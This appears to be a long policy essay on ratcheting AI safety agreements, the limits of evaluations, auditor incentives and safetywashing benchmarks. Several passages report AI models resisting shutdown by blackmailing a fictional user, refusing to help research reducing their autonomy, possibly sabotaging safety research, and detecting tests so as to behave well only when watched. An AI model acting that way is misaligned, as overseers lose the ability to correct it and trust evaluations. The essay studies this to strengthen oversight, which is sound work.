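Under most agreements, the existing terms stay in force until the parties agree on new ones, so a single reluctant party can block a change. Negotiators can reverse this with default tightening, in which a stricter term takes effect on a set date unless the parties agree to stop it. Review dates oblige the parties to revisit the terms. A capability trigger brings in a stricter term once AI models reach a specified capability. A funding clause pays for research on the tools that inspectors will need later. In a floor statement, the parties declare the deal a minimum and promise not to use it to argue against stricter rules.

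An invented schedule for a deal among developers shows how these clauses could fit together.

| When | What the text requires | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Developers wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in AI research, and embedded evaluators read the usage logs | Starting term |
| From January 2027 | Each developer pays 0.1% of its spending on computing into an independent fund for verification research | Funding |
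| July 2027 | The wait rises to 30 days unless all parties agree to postpone the increase | Default tightening |
| Every six months | Evaluators publish what their checks missed, and the parties vote on stricter terms | Review date |
| Within a week of the trigger | The wait rises to 90 days for everyone once evaluators find that AI can do most of any developer's research unsupervised | Capability trigger |
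| Throughout | These terms are a minimum, and no party may cite them against a stricter law | Floor statement |

Tightening the terms by default is dangerous if the evaluators aren't ready to check them, because stricter terms give companies more reason to cheat. The parties could require the evaluators to confirm that they can check each stricter term before it takes effect. But then a company that disliked the new term would have a reason to obstruct the evaluators.

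The capability trigger is a form of if-then commitment, which Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it.

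People who expect the capability soon can sign such a commitment alongside people who think it may never arrive, since the doubters expect to do little more than run tests. This makes it easier to get companies to agree to expensive safeguards before they know whether they will need them. However, nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a model has the capability, so developers rely mostly on easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model may do badly on these because the testers prompted it poorly, or do well because it had memorized the answers. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when a model seems to be getting close to the capability.

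In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed that when one company's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, a whole group of developers should stop developing and releasing similar models until they have analysed the danger and put safeguards in place. They described four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal duty. Developers could begin with the voluntary version and work towards the legal one, although antitrust rules may be an obstacle. Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as a failed test and which models are similar, so developers would also have to settle both.

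### What revision has done so far

In December 2024, Karnofsky likened early safety commitments to a first software release, arguing that mature risk management for AI could take decades. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions.

Two years later, revisions have both strengthened and weakened companies' commitments. Companies have strengthened some terms that let outsiders examine their work. The signatories of the White House accord added a deadline for hiring auditors after about nine weeks, and Anthropic gave METR more freedom to publish as their talks went on. But when Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy, it removed the promise to pause. Judging companies only by how often they revise would count that rewrite in Anthropic's favour.

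These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that companies find it easier to accept observers than to stop work. They also show a weakness in the comparison with software. A company that releases a worse version of its product tends to lose customers, but one that weakens its own safety rules may lose very little unless employees, rivals or governments object. Early, imperfect rules are therefore more likely to improve if the company can't loosen them on its own.

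### A treaty in six stages

The fullest plan for building up to an ambitious agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The paper also describes one possible path to the treaty.

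| Stage | What governments do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips, and start research on verification |
| 2 | Open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and data centres, and announce large training runs beforehand |
| 3 | Negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying what chips are doing |
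| 4 | Put the full treaty into force |
| 5 | Use the time to work on alignment and prepare society for superintelligence |
| 6 | Build superintelligence safely |

Under the full treaty, nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site. Developers have already exceeded the training limit. Scher and colleagues' conference version (2026) puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

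The stages therefore tighten unevenly. Through stage 3, governments give up some secrecy but can still train whatever they like. In stage 4 they give up frontier training altogether. The plan has no dates, and no clause moves governments automatically from one stage to the next. By stage 3 they would have trained inspectors and tested tools. They might also have learned something about whether to trust each other, because each would have told the other where its data centres were. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't yet the political will for the treaty, and good inspectors alone wouldn't create it.

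Once the treaty was in force, governments would find it hard to weaken, and leaving it would be far harder than rewriting a company policy. Amendments would need consensus on an Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could block changes that made the treaty weaker or stricter. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

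A fixed computing limit can also become weaker over time, because better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would allow a model that needed 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the start. MIRI's treaty would restrict research on algorithms, which should slow this down, and its thresholds can change after it takes effect. A narrower deal with a fixed computing limit and no restriction on research would need regular tightening to stay as strict.

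### Can a ratchet keep up with AI?

MIRI's draft treaty schedules its first review after three years, although Scher and colleagues say this interval may have to be shorter. If the treaty took effect in January 2027, the review would take place in 2030, but leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to have fully automated AI research by 2028.

Other parts of a ratchet are slow too. If a deal added one term per quarter, a developer would need three years to learn from a dozen easy terms what it could learn from one demanding term in a single quarter. A 14-day wait that doubled every six months from January 2027 would not pass 90 days until July 2028.

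In Gan's model, if computing power doubles every six months during a pause, the time a cheating country needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.74 after two years. Matching safety research that each country can verify would extend the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 months to 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would make cooperation impossible from the start. These illustrative periods are all well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop frontier development together.

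This is a strong reason to fund inspectors and tools early, since cheaper monitoring would support a deeper deal and keep one possible for longer. Capability triggers also look more useful than review dates, because they take effect sooner when AI advances faster. Developers that began with a two-week wait might have time for only two or three increases before AI could do most of their research, so each increase would have to be large. But a larger next increase gives an unreliable company more reason to behave well until it arrives.

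## How a passed check can give false assurance

A small deal can grow only if people trust the inspectors' reports, but critics such as Westover fear that people will trust them too much. A company can keep every term of an agreement, hire an honest assessor and pass a real test, yet still leave the public less safe, because people take bigger risks with a model they think is safe.

A passed check can give false assurance in three ways. The assessors may test for only some dangers, for example by testing what a model knows about biology but not whether it would sabotage research. They may miss problems of the kind they were looking for. Or readers may conclude more from a pass than it supports, for example by treating a report of no deception in 50 scenarios as proof that the model is honest.

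### What a pass is worth

Suppose 20 out of 100 new models have a serious hidden flaw. Testers find the flaw in 8 of the 20 (40%) and miss it in the other 12. They also wrongly flag 4 of the 80 sound models (5%). Of the 88 models that pass, 12 have the flaw. A pass is therefore real but fairly weak evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to 13.6%.

If testers look for only half of the flaws that exist and find 80% of those, they find only 40% overall. Even if they found every flaw they looked for, they would still miss half.

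Suppose that after a pass the developer uses the model 50% more for risky work, such as running unsupervised on the company's own systems. If harm rises in proportion to use, the expected harm from the model goes from 20 units before the test to about 13.6 × 1.5 = 20.4 afterwards. The extra use cancels the whole reduction in expected harm, even though the pass was accurate.

Testing still helps slightly in this example, because the developer also learns about 8 flawed models. If it withdraws or fixes all of them, the other 12, used 50% more, do as much harm as 18 flawed models would have done before. Without testing, the figure would be 20. In general, let *s* be the share of flaws that testers find, *m* the use of a passed model compared with its use if nobody had tested it, and *r* the same ratio for a flawed model that failed. Testing increases total harm if

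*m*(1 − *s*) + *rs* > 1.

False alarms don't appear in this condition because they deprive the developer of useful work but don't cause this kind of harm. For models that pass, the table shows how many times more a developer can use them before testing does more harm than good.

| Share of flaws found | Developer stops using flawed models that fail | Developer halves their use | Developer ignores the failure |
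|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A developer that ignores bad results makes things worse by expanding use at all after good ones, however skilled the testers are.

Misreading a pass can do much more damage than the missed flaws. If the developer wrongly believes that testers find 90% of flaws, it will estimate a 2.6% chance that a passed model has a flaw. If it was comfortable with the original risk, it might then use the model almost eight times as much. The model's expected harm would be more than five times what it was before the test.

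### What AI assessors don't get to see

Until recently, outside assessors often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do serious harm inside the company before its release, such as by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends heavily on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs. Apollo does embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the Hugging Face attack did happen during OpenAI's own testing.

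Assessors who do get a model early enough may have little time with it. SecureBio agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

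Even a thorough test may not predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the settings where people test it. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, gives an example about usefulness rather than safety. AI agents can do many programming tasks, but in a randomized trial by METR, software developers who used AI tools took longer to finish their work.

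Mallen thinks the tests have some value. He believes there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they don't do so for some long-term goal beyond it. That is valuable to know, but it is much narrower than a finding that the models are safe.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each one came from. They picked the questions that worked best for each model, because models respond differently to the same wording.

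The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, so current models may do better.

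The researchers also found that the models' ratings depended partly on style. The models tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini. Which model had written the replies explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. The public transcripts also may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

*EvalDetectBench* also doesn't measure whether models consider unprompted that they might be in a test, which is different from recognizing a test when asked. Other researchers have found very different rates of models mentioning this possibility in their written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely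 rare. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. This worked for all six, though far from perfectly.

It is still unclear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem also shifted models' behaviour by altering their awareness of a test, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects in reasoning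 models with public weights.

If flawed models recognized half of the tests that would have exposed them, and behaved well in those, the testers in the earlier example would find 20% of flaws instead of 40%. A pass would then reduce the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17.4%. The effect could be much worse for the most dangerous flaws, since a deceptive model has the most reason to watch for tests. A model might also behave worse in a test because it recognizes that nothing real is at stake, causing a false alarm.

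Assessors can refuse to give a verdict when they suspect a model is behaving well because it knows it is being tested. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and cited the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. That was better than reporting a pass, but it left Anthropic and everyone else not knowing whether the model was aligned.

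### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some assessors miss problems because they would rather not find them. Economists measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have had to hire private auditors since 1996 to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, carried on under the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

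- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 or so that plants paid under the old system.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

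Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was especially large for particles in the air. The auditors put 7% of these readings above the limit, while the engineers put 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors usually charged less than an honest audit would cost to carry out, so some probably hadn't taken the measurements at all.

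By the earlier calculation, a pass was almost no evidence that a plant complied. According to the engineers' readings, 41% of plants met the limit on particles, but the auditors passed 93%. Even if every plant that met the limit passed, only 44% of the plants that passed complied.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors did the work. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

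Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The result also depended on a powerful regulator, which had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest reports about AI models may achieve less if nobody can act on them.

### Who chooses and pays the people who assess AI

Some AI companies' arrangements look a lot like Gujarat's old system. In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to NPR, Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Accenture may be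 large enough not to need the evaluation fee, but it still has an interest in protecting that deal.

Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a common pool. METR already takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that they give it free use of their products and access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal ties to people at AI companies, including close friends and partners.

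More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter setting out what they think independence requires. Clubic described Anthropic's own requirements for the most trusted evaluators. The table compares both sets of requirements with the reformed system in Gujarat.

| | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Anthropic's requirements | Gujarat after the reform |
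|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | Anthropic | Researchers, at random |
| Pay | No reward that depends on findings; funding that continues after unwelcome ones | No financial dependence on Anthropic | Fixed fee from a pool, later adjusted for accuracy |
| Other ties | No ownership and no other significant business | No shares and no operational dependence | At most three years in a row at one plant, as before |
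| Access | Like that of highly privileged employees | Includes training and safeguards | Visits in three seasons of the year |
| Checks on the assessor | Several evaluators, who may publish their disagreements | Deep expertise, including in how evaluations go wrong | Independent engineers repeat a fifth of readings |

Accenture would fail the letter's test because of its other business. The letter is also stricter than the position of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member companies say outside assessments should be used "where appropriate".

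Even the letter leaves the choice of assessor to the company. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants chose their auditors and could hire someone else the next year. Banning payments that depend on findings wouldn't remove this incentive. An assessor with its own funds would have it too, because it would still need the company to invite it back. A regulator or a jointly funded body could choose the assessors instead, but it would have few to choose from. NPR reported one estimate that only a few dozen organizations worldwide do this work.

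The repeat readings would be harder to copy, because a second AI evaluator who repeats a test may miss the same hidden flaw, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney and learn whether the auditor told the truth. Developers could instead give assessors some models in which researchers have planted a flaw, and count how often the assessors find it. Researchers already build such models, including one trained to write an extra kind of note in its code only when it classifies a task as a test. The share of planted flaws that assessors found would give readers an estimate of *s*, which they now have to guess. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

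### Do readers notice the limits?

If assessors stayed away, the public would have to rely on the developer's word. If the developer would call its model safe whether or not it was, that word would give people no information, and the chance of a flaw in the earlier example would stay at 20%. Some people would trust the developer anyway and be just as falsely assured. A weak test by an honest outsider is better than that, as long as people don't mistake it for a strong one.

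Assessors can try to prevent that mistake by publishing what they couldn't do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside four developers, begins with the dates of the assessment and a statement about whether redactions hid anything important to its conclusions. Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess, according to the terms Mowshowitz quoted.

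Readers may not notice the stated limits of a check. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that AI models had tried to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut them down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most press coverage did not make clear that the researchers had repeatedly tried to provoke blackmail. The UK's AI Security Institute complained that year that people often exaggerate what such tests show. In this case the missing caveat made models look more dangerous, but readers may well overlook the limits of a reassuring result too.

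Officials at Gujarat's regulator knew that the pollution audits were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. False passes didn't fool them, but the regulator lost the information it needed to punish the worst polluters. People who learn to distrust every report will also ignore the accurate ones.

Neither case shows how much confidence people gain from a favourable AI safety report, or how much a page of limitations reduces it. Researchers could find out by giving legislative staff, insurers and AI company managers the same report with and without that page, and asking how likely they think the model is to have a serious flaw.

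Negotiators don't have to wait for the answer, because they can specify in an agreement what a pass allows a developer to do. In the earlier example, suppose that a pass lets risky use rise by only 20% and a failure stops it altogether. The 12 missed models would then do as much harm as 14.4 did before, well below the original 20, even if everyone at the company believed that a pass meant the model was safe. Assessors would have to check the usage logs as well as the model, but logs don't have the problem that a model may behave differently when it is tested.

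## How measured terms can pull effort away from alignment research

Checking usage logs as well as models takes skilled people, many of whom could be doing alignment research instead. A company that takes the extra testers from its alignment teams could slow that research even if it keeps every term of the deal.

Schools have a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even when the bonus is based on an accurate measure.

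### Rewarding one task out of two

Suppose a worker divides effort between a measured task, *t*<sub>1</sub>, and an unmeasured one, *t*<sub>2</sub>. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. Effort costs the worker *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>). The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays:

*C*<sub>1</sub> = α and *C*<sub>2</sub> = 0.

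In the second equation, the worker does some of the unmeasured task without a bonus, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point.

If the employer raises the bonus, the worker puts more effort into the measured task. When this makes the other task more tiring, the worker cuts back on it, by *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> units for every extra unit of measured work. Here *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much a unit of measured work adds to the cost of the next unit of unmeasured work, and *C*<sub>22</sub> is how much a unit of unmeasured work adds to it. If one more unit of each task is worth *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> to the employer, the best bonus is

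α = (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>²/*C*<sub>22</sub>)).

The numerator is what the employer gains from the extra measured work minus what it loses on the other task. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (*r*).

If the tasks don't affect each other, *C*<sub>12</sub> is zero and the employer should pay an ordinary bonus. If they compete one for one and are equally valuable at the margin, the numerator is zero, so the best bonus is zero even if the measure is perfect. If doing one task makes the other easier, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative and the bonus should be larger than usual.

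In an AI deal, the company is the worker, and the rivals, legislators and customers who reward it for good test results are the employer. The result applies only if evaluations and alignment research compete for the same people, computing power or attention. The company must also already be doing some alignment research without a reward, since otherwise there would be none to lose. Long before any deal rewarded evaluations, OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly couldn't get the computing power it had been promised, so the amount of research at risk may sometimes be small.

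### A hundred researchers

Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers, with *e* of them working on evaluations and *a* on alignment. Let the value of their work be 3√*e* + 6√*a*. The square roots mean each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Evaluations | Alignment | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split of 100 people | 20 | 80 | 67.1 |
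| A deal moves 40 people to evaluations | 60 | 40 | 61.2 |
| A deal adds 30 new evaluators to the best split | 50 | 80 | 74.9 |

When staff are split between the two jobs in the best way, one more evaluator would add as much as one more alignment researcher, so moving people from one job to the other can only do harm. Hiring 30 evaluators from outside helps, and nearly as much as dividing the same 30 recruits between the two jobs in the best way, which would bring the developer to 76.5.

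A deal can also draw some people from alignment without lowering the safety value. If it requires 60 evaluators, the developer needs 40 more than it had, and the safety value holds as long as at least 14 of those 40 are new recruits.

The effect also depends on how a developer divided its staff before the deal. A developer with only 5 evaluators and 95 alignment researchers has a safety value of 65.2, and a deal that moved 15 of those researchers to evaluations would raise it to 67.1. The objection to measured terms therefore depends on whether safety budgets are fixed and whether developers were testing too little before they signed.

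### Are safety budgets fixed?

Anthropic's recent staff moves suggest that a developer can add safety staff without drawing them from alignment research. The dozens of technical employees who had moved to safety work by the end of November came mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models for users, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so few, if any, came from alignment research. The further 100 or more include some senior technical leaders. One hundred people is about 4% of the company's headcount, which Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) put at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025.

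But Mathur gives one total for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei could announce that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, but nobody can count progress on alignment that way. If its managers want results they can show to regulators, most of the new staff may well end up in security.

Outside the companies, the number of people working on safety has grown. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from his estimate of 300 in 2022. He classed METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as evaluation organizations. All three started in 2023 and together had 100 staff. If both totals are right, other technical safety work also grew, from about 300 people to 500.

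These figures are rough because McAleese worked from team pages, LinkedIn and research output, and he included more organizations the second time. Some readers thought he had undercounted the developers' staff. He listed 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, without dividing them between evaluations and alignment. His figures also cannot show how many of the 100 evaluators would otherwise have done alignment research.

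Published papers also suggest that alignment research and testing can grow together. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and paid less attention to problems in products already in use, such as bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk matters such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

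However, Strauss and colleagues count training a chatbot to follow instructions as alignment, and companies have commercial reasons to improve that training anyway. Research on controlling much more capable systems could have shrunk within that category without anyone noticing. The papers in the study also stop in March 2025, well before Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded evaluators, and companies don't publish everything they do.

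The available data can't settle whether measured terms take people from alignment research, because no frontier developer appears to publish how it divides its safety staff or spending between meeting such terms and doing that research. Budgets are probably flexible over several years but much less so over a few months, because experienced people are scarce. McAleese estimated that technical safety staff were growing by 21% a year, which is about 125 people on a base of 600. A deal that suddenly needed 100 more evaluators would use up most of a year's growth.

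### Searching under the streetlight

Some critics think researchers drift towards easy problems even without a deal. John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), compared most AI safety researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there. He thinks they choose tractable problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. A commenter on the forum post *What’s the deal with evals* speculated that funders have the same habit. Someone who pays for an evaluation can point to it afterwards, whereas theoretical research often produces nothing tangible. AI companies also like evaluations, so funders can expect the companies to use them.

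Wentworth was writing almost two years before the pledges of September 2026, so those deals can't have caused the habit he describes. But if he is right, they could do more damage than the first example suggested. Suppose 40 of the 100 researchers already work on evaluations before anyone signs. A deal that moves another 40 lowers the safety value from 65.4 to 53.7, twice the loss from moving 40 when starting at the best split.

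Not all critics of evaluations want the effort to go to alignment research. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, complained in *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* that evaluation organizations had drawn attention and resources away from work on regulation. The adviser would prefer funders and staff to spend their time informing lawmakers and the public, which would not add researchers to alignment teams.

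### The safetywashing study

A deal can also go wrong by rewarding a safety score that rises whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common such scores were. Its title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of capability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They gave each model one capability score, using the weighted combination of results that varied most from model to model (the first principal component). This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. For each safety benchmark, a standard test that is supposed to measure some aspect of safety, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on the benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that more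 capable models always did better on the benchmark, and −1 means that they always did worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
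| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating back the answer a user wants | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on two American university entrance exams in mathematics have a correlation of about 0.82. Several of the safety benchmarks correlated about that strongly with general capability.

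A high correlation means that the score will probably rise anyway as models improve. The property still matters, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect. TruthfulQA results also had a correlation of 0.83 with the computing power used in training. If a deal required better TruthfulQA results every year, a company could comply by training bigger models, without assigning anyone to work on evaluations or alignment. The deal would then encourage companies to scale up their models, which many of its supporters want to slow down.

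A warning from a benchmark's creators may not prevent this. BBQ, a bias test, had a set of questions that its creators included as a point of comparison, and scores on that set correlated with capability at 0.77. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had nevertheless presented results on it as a measure of safety.

The models in the study are now more than two years old, and the correlations may differ for current models. The main terms that developers agreed to in 2026 also concern access, audits or waiting, not minimum scores. The White House accord is more likely to have this problem, because each signatory could favour tests on which capable models do well.

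Ren and colleagues advised creators of safety benchmarks to report each benchmark's correlation with capability. They suspected that this correlation is weaker for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it knows, but warned against assuming so without measuring it.

Some later work has moved towards testing behaviour in realistic settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), for example, researchers gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that even a good test of a model can't show how the finished product will behave. In one of its experiments, wrapping two models in the same software raised one's score on a measure to the maximum and left the other's unchanged. The paper recommends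 that evaluators report the exact configuration they tested and state what their results do and don't support, and it argues that more benchmarks of models' answers wouldn't help.

### When evaluations help alignment research

Defenders of evaluations can reply that alignment researchers need to know what to fix. The AI Security Institute's case study found initial evidence that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not tend to sabotage safety research, but that models often refused to help with research that would reduce models' autonomy. That fault is specific enough for an alignment team to work on, and the team has good reason to fix it because it increasingly relies on such models for help with its own research. METR and Redwood Research likewise gave OpenAI a list of weaknesses in its monitoring system.

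Suppose this help adds half of √(*ea*) to the value in the earlier example, so that each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. Moving from 20 evaluators to 60 then lowers the safety value only from 87.1 to 85.7. A smaller move, to 36 evaluators and 64 alignment researchers, raises it to 90. If evaluations are this useful, a deal that draws some people away from alignment research can improve safety.

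That reply is incomplete, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model a worker responds to how hard each task is and how it is rewarded, not to how much more the employer values the tasks together. A company that gets credit only for evaluations may therefore move too many people into them, even if every evaluation makes alignment research more valuable to the public. The company will voluntarily do more alignment research only if evaluations make that research easier or cheaper for it. This may happen with faults that tests can expose, but it is less likely with faults they miss.

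### Terms that protect unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom also modeled how an employer should divide many tasks between two equally able workers. They found that one worker should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with strong rewards only for the second. AI companies could similarly leave evaluations to outsiders or a separate team, and avoid judging alignment researchers by test results. METR's work at Anthropic partly fits this arrangement, because METR employs its own staff. But a separate team inside a company gives alignment researchers little protection if the same executives can cut the researchers' budget to pay for that team.

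Another way to encourage a task that nobody can measure is to restrict the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this idea to explain why an employer might let a salesperson on commission do more personal business at work than an official on a fixed salary. The commission already gives the salesperson a reason to get back to work, so the employer has less need to restrict personal business.

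Anthropic's 14-day wait is a rule of this kind, because it exempts safety research. For two weeks the alignment team has less competition for the best available research assistant, and nobody has to measure the quality of the team's work. A cap on computing power for capability research could have a larger effect if the company were free to use the rest for safety. So some measured terms may push effort towards alignment research. Critics of measured deals have a better case against terms that require tests than against terms that require restraint.

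Negotiators who want more tests could also require a minimum number of alignment researchers. In the first example, a deal that required 60 evaluators and at least 80 alignment researchers would force the developer to hire 40 people, and the safety value would rise to 76.9. Fewer companies would agree to this, because hiring costs more than reassigning existing staff. A company could cheat by giving evaluators a new job title, but an embedded evaluator who talks to them about their work would probably notice.

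## Whether a modest deal takes the place of a harder one

Companies refuse many strict terms, so negotiators may have to choose between a modest deal and none. Critics worry that the modest deal will make a strict law less likely later.

The checked deal in the earlier game was worth 1.6 to each party per period. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10. If signing the deal cuts the chance of that law by 16 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, which cancels the deal's benefit. If signing raises the chance by 16 points, the deal is worth 3.2 in total.

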